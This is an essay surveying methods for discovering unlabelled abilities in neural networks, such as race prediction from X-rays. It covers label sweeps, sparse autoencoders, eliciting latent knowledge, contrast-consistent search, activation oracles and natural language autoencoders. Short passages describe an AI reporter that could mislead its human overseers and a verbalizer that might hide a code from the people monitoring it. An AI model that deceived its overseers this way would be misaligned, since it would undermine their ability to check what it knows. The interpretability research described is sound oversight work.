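If the teaching succeeded, it would show that people can learn to see at least part of the signal in the X-rays, so the signal is not really imperceptible. The networks might still use a different part from the one people learn, because the signal is available in several places.

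The feature could still exist even if people failed to learn it, because fifteen minutes of practice is very little compared with a network's training. Some features may also be impossible for people to see however long they train, such as Burns and colleagues' brightness counts or the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues planted in photographs. For features like these, it is better to train a simple statistical model on the measured feature alone than to train a person, as in the work on Alzheimer's disease.

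## Searching for abilities nobody has named

Gichoya and colleagues thought of training networks to predict patients' race from X-rays, and they could do so because hospitals had recorded race in their databases. Without those records, diagnostic networks would still have encoded race, but probably nobody would have noticed.

Researchers might find abilities like this one by testing every label they have, looking for patterns in a network's activations without labels, training a language model to describe the activations, or having one model invent tests for another. These methods differ in what a researcher must already have and in what could confirm a discovery.

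### Testing every label on record

A label sweep repeats the race experiment for many variables. A researcher passes the images through a frozen encoder once, trains a small classifier on the activations for each variable, and checks which classifiers work on new patients. Lucky results are a minor problem if the dataset is large. The AUC of a useless classifier varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

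$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of test patients in the two classes. With 1,000 patients in each, this is 0.013. Even in a sweep over 1,000 variables, an AUC above about 0.55 is unlikely to be chance.

In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) searched across many organs rather than many variables. They tried to predict sex, age group and self-reported race from 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue, covering 25 organs and 257,322 patients in New York's Mount Sinai Health System. A frozen foundation model turned each small tile of a slide into 384 numbers. A second network learned how much weight to give each tile and combined the tiles' numbers into a prediction.

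| Attribute | Organs | Mean AUC | Lowest | Highest | Mean AUC after balancing groups in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 19 | 0.828 | 0.594 (pancreas) | 0.970 (stomach) | 0.822 |
| Age group | 25 | 0.733 | 0.545 (pancreas) | 0.882 (breast) | 0.726 |
| Race | 25 | 0.662 | 0.526 (pancreas) | 0.793 (skin) | 0.644 |

The tests for sex left out the breast, the prostate and the female reproductive organs. The AUC for race isn't comparable with the 0.98 for chest X-rays because it averages five categories, including "Other", for which the networks did little better than chance. The figures for age may be too high because the researchers divided those data by case instead of by patient, so tissue from one person could appear in both the training and the test set.

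Differences in diagnosis explain little of the signal. When Chen and colleagues evaluated the networks only among cases with similar diagnoses, the mean AUC fell by 0.022 for age, 0.012 for race and 0.010 for sex. Networks they trained on small groups of cases matched by diagnosis still predicted sex from stomach tissue with an AUC of 0.865 and race from skin with an AUC of 0.728. The mean AUC for sex dropped to 0.697 with matched groups and to 0.702 with random groups, so matching accounted for only about 0.005 of the drop.

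The study did not localize the features responsible. For three of the strongest signals, the researchers had a language model search the medical literature for possible explanations. The suggested explanations for the race signal in skin were pigment in the outer layer and differences in which body parts and conditions doctors biopsy. For the sex signal in the stomach, they were differences in cancer types and in how the stomach lining responds to infection. These hypotheses are untested, but the pigment explanation has some support because the same group's earlier work used attention maps and ablation to trace part of the skin signal to the outer layer. The stomach signal is stronger and has no explanation as obvious.

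A sweep can find only what someone has recorded, though it may detect a missing attribute through a proxy. Suppose that a database lacks race but lists each patient's district, and that Black patients make up 60 percent of one district and 20 percent of another. By the formula used earlier for an imbalance between men and women, a network that detects race with an AUC of 0.98 could tell the districts apart with an AUC of

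$$0.5 + (0.6 - 0.2)(0.98 - 0.5) \approx 0.69$$

The researcher would learn that X-rays reveal where people live and would have to work out why. Pollution, income and the local hospital's scanner would all be plausible explanations.

Confirming a result is easier in a sweep than in any other search, because researchers can check the prediction against the records of new patients. Finding out whether people can make the same prediction would require a separate study with human readers.

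### Looking for patterns without labels

A sparse autoencoder searches activations without labels. It rewrites a network's activations $x$ as a longer list of features $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, trained one on a chest X-ray model with the standard equations:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

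$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ to minimise $L$. The first term of $L$ is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that adds up the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Since only a few features can be active for any one image, each feature tends to capture a pattern that recurs across many images. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest feature values.

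The penalty also limits what the autoencoder can find. Suppose that a property, when present, moves the activations a distance $a$ along a direction of its own. A feature with value $z$ for that property leaves an error of $(a - z)^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda z$. The total is smallest at

$$z^* = \max\!\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

A property that shifts the activations by less than $\lambda/2$ therefore gets no feature. The shift could still predict race almost perfectly, because prediction depends on the size of the shift relative to the other variation in that direction, and that variation may be tiny.

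Autoencoders trained on language models miss some of what the models know. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an autoencoder with 34 million features trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, which had features for only about 60 percent of the London boroughs even though the model could list them all. The paper also cites evidence that autoencoders with different random starting weights learn substantially different features. The absence of a race feature would therefore prove little, and a researcher who found one should check that it reappears in another training run.

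Good reconstruction doesn't show that the features mean anything. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations for 909,873 CT and MRI images. The autoencoders explained up to 94 percent of the variation in a trained medical network's activations, and up to 92 percent for an untrained network of the same design. But the features from the untrained network were of little use for recognising anatomy (AUC 0.61 to 0.65, against 0.91 for the trained network's original activations).

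### How features get their names

A trained feature is only a number that is high for some images and low for others. To name it, researchers collect the images where it is highest and ask a person or a language model what those images have in common. They can then test whether a judge, usually another model, can use the name to pick out new images that activate the feature.

Renzulli and colleagues used MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, to name features and to test the names. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) studied MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays. It scored names by F1, which is high when a name picks out most of the samples that activate a feature and few others. Wesp and colleagues tested names only for the 100 most coherent features of each network, and the judge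 had to choose the right name from five.

| Study | Features | Names that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Renzulli and colleagues | 8,192 | 21 distinct names with accuracy of about 70% or more (guessing gives 50%) |
| Bouzid and colleagues | 16,384 | 288 with F1 above 0.75; 7,500 had F1 below 0.5 |
| Wesp and colleagues | Best 100 per network | 70 and 83 (guessing gives 20) |

Most of the successful names for chest X-ray features describe things radiologists already know, such as fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart or a chest tube. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) found that the leading features for mammograms often matched the marked location of a lump or calcification, and that some revealed confounders. Much of what autoencoders extract still has no name. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026), a study of prostate slides, 69 named features accounted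 for a median of 31 to 45 percent of the activation in tumour tissue, and at most 17 percent elsewhere.

Naming by inspection is least likely to work for an ability like race prediction. Suppose one feature of a chest X-ray autoencoder tracks race perfectly. The twenty images that activate it most might all come from Black patients, but a radiologist would see nothing obvious in common among them. A language model would probably still suggest a name, based on whatever a few of the images happened to share. The name would fail its test, and researchers would set the feature aside as uninterpretable, along with thousands of others.

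Bouzid and colleagues' method makes this even more likely, because the model that named the features saw only text. The researchers doubted that it could read X-rays reliably. The model could not correctly name a feature that responds to something in the image that no report mentions. It gave many of the low-scoring features generic descriptions, such as a comparison of current and earlier images.

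### Matching features to outside records

Researchers can label features without looking at what each one responds to, by comparing them with recorded variables. *GeoSAE* (Nerrise, Yin and colleagues, 2026) did this for a brain MRI model, using 13,218 scans from the Alzheimer's collection ADNI. Age affects both the brain and the risk of Alzheimer's disease, so *GeoSAE* used partial correlations, as OSCAR does, to remove its influence. It then labeled each feature with the recorded variable that had the strongest significant partial correlation with it.

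Sixteen features labelled this way predicted which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease, with an AUC of about 0.75. Using all 768 original activations gave an AUC of 0.73, and the difference is within sampling error. Features labelled with other illnesses did no better than chance, which suggests the labels are informative. Nerrise and colleagues labelled the features and tested the prediction in the same collection, so the test isn't fully independent, although the features behaved similarly in an Australian collection.

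Features can also be compared with records that don't describe patients. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) compares features of tissue images with counts of gene transcripts from the same patch of tissue. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) checked 82,525 features of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, against five biological databases. About 52 percent matched at least one entry. The comparison can't show whether the rest are noise or reflect biology missing from the databases.

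Matching finds an attribute only if it is on record, just as a label sweep does. A researcher could narrow down the unnamed features without such a record by using repeat X-rays of the same patients. For each feature $j$, let

$$R_j = \frac{\text{variance of } z_j \text{ between patients}}{\text{total variance of } z_j}$$

A feature that reflects race, sex or bone structure should change little between a patient's visits, so $R_j$ would be close to 1. It would be lower for a feature that reflects exposure or a passing infection. Features with a high $R_j$ and no workable name would make a good shortlist. Banerjee and colleagues could read race from a network trained only to recognise individual patients, which suggests that race would leave a stable trace. The shortlist would also include features that reflect old surgery, chronic illness or the scanner at a patient's usual hospital. Researchers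 would then have to collect new information about some of the patients to learn what each feature tracks.

### Questions without an answer key

Sometimes researchers know what they want to ask a model but can't check its answers. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described this problem in 2021 as "eliciting latent knowledge". In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's activations might encode the theft even though the video looks normal.

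The owners could train a "reporter", a program that reads the activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But they can supply correct answers only for cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that translates the activations faithfully gets the same score as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two differ only when the video misleads people, and the training data contain no labels for those cases. A reporter trained on radiologists' descriptions of X-rays could fail in the same way, by learning to give a radiologist's answer, which would never include a patient's race.

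In 2022, Collin Burns and other researchers proposed contrast-consistent search, which replaces the missing answers with a rule of logic. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" ($x^+$) and one with "no" ($x^-$). A linear probe assigns each statement a probability $p$ of being true, based on the language model's activations. Training minimises

$$L = \underbrace{\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

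The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term prevents the probe from meeting this condition by always outputting 0.5. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues replied in 2023 that the loss does not single out truth. Let $h(q)$ be any property that is either 0 or 1 for each question $q$, such as whether the question has an even number of words. A probe with

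$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

has a loss of exactly zero. A linear probe can't represent every such property, but it can find one that stands out in the activations. When the researchers added a fictional person's opinion to the prompts, the probe tended to find that opinion instead of the correct answer.

If someone asked a vision-language model whether each patient in a set of X-rays was Black, the probe might therefore separate the patients by sex instead, with an equally low loss. The method also does not determine which side of the split means "yes", since swapping the two sides leaves a perfect probe's loss at zero. It requires a question stated in words, and confirming the result requires correct answers for at least some cases.

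### Training a model to describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples, including both questions about a model's instructions and exercises in predicting the text before or after a given point. On Cywiński and colleagues' secret-word models, an oracle recovered the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used activations.

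An oracle can be wrong or miss what is there. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, and that keeping only answers that recur across repeated samples reduces the errors. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts, so a concept may be present even if an oracle doesn't mention it. Oracles also depend on someone thinking of the right question.

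Natural language autoencoders don't need a question. In the version by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of a language model, the verbalizer $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a short text. Another copy, the reconstructor $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

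$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert_2^2$$

Both copies first learn from summaries written by Claude, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its starting style. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that successful reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that the text is true. If the verbalizer wrote "football" for every activation about tax and "tax" for every one about football, a reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap and rebuild both perfectly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time,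 but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which barely affected reconstruction. This is good evidence against a code in the wording, but a consistent swap of meanings would survive translation. They also compared the descriptions with the text the model had been reading. Many specific claims were false, and the rate of false claims did not fall during training. Claims about general themes, and claims that recurred at several points in the text, were more reliable. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly judges each claim separately instead of relying on one reconstruction score.

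Claims about the model's own processing are harder to verify because there is no text to compare them with. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even implausible descriptions false, because they might reflect something in the computation. Researchers can edit a description, rebuild the activation from it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-finished poem, the model's rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal link, but not that the original words describe the activation correctly.

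Outside evidence is more convincing. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The descriptions had led them to a fault they didn't know about and could verify.

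### Knowledge that a model cannot report

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a test that resembles the race problem. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, had to infer the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It saw either the text or a few descriptions of its own activations from reading that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost all 32 phrasings of the question.

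The activations therefore seem to contain information about the author that the model could not report from the text. Some of the gain could come from the verbalizer, which is also a language model and may draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. The ability is also hidden only relative to a weak model, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

With longer training, reconstruction improved but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information more useful for reconstruction replaces information that is less useful for it. Sparse autoencoders have the same bias, so both methods may lose a weak but important signal.

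This approach has one advantage for race in X-rays, because race has an ordinary name even though nobody can name the cue. If a vision-language model encodes race, a verbalizer might write that the patient is Black without anyone having asked, and researchers would need labels only to check such descriptions against a sample of patients' records. The description might not mention race at all, and if it did, it would still not say what in the image conveyed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words. The method also requires a model that can use language, so it wouldn't work on an ordinary X-ray classifier.

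### Letting a model invent the tests

All of the searches inside a network require access to its activations. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, looked for abilities in behaviour alone. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject":

1. The scientist sees some earlier tasks and proposes a new type of task, written as a program with instructions and a way to score answers.
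2. It discards the proposal if it is too similar to existing tasks.
3. The subject attempts the task several times.
4. The system records an ability if the subject consistently succeeds and a weakness if it consistently fails.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks for about 10 cents each. The tasks included logic puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three simple arithmetic steps in order. Human reviewers considered 92 percent of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, though less often on very difficult tasks, where an unfamiliar ability is most likely to appear.

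The results depend on the scientist's ideas. As the scientist, Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 2,873 tasks for the same subject, many of them more abstract, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echoes. About a fifth of GPT-4o's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so it had not run out of ideas, but we can't infer from this how many abilities its proposals would never cover. Both models date from 2024, and Lu and colleagues expect stronger models to be better scientists.

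The search needs a way to score answers and a scientist model that can propose the task. A program can score some tasks that neither people nor the scientist model could solve. For example, it can encrypt a message and check whether the subject model recovers it, because it has the original. The result is easy to confirm with new messages. But a program can't generate a real patient's X-ray along with the patient's race. The experiments by Lu and colleagues used only text and a single reply per task. Even if a later version included images, the scientist model would have to propose guessing race from an X-ray, and it would need hospital records to score the guesses.
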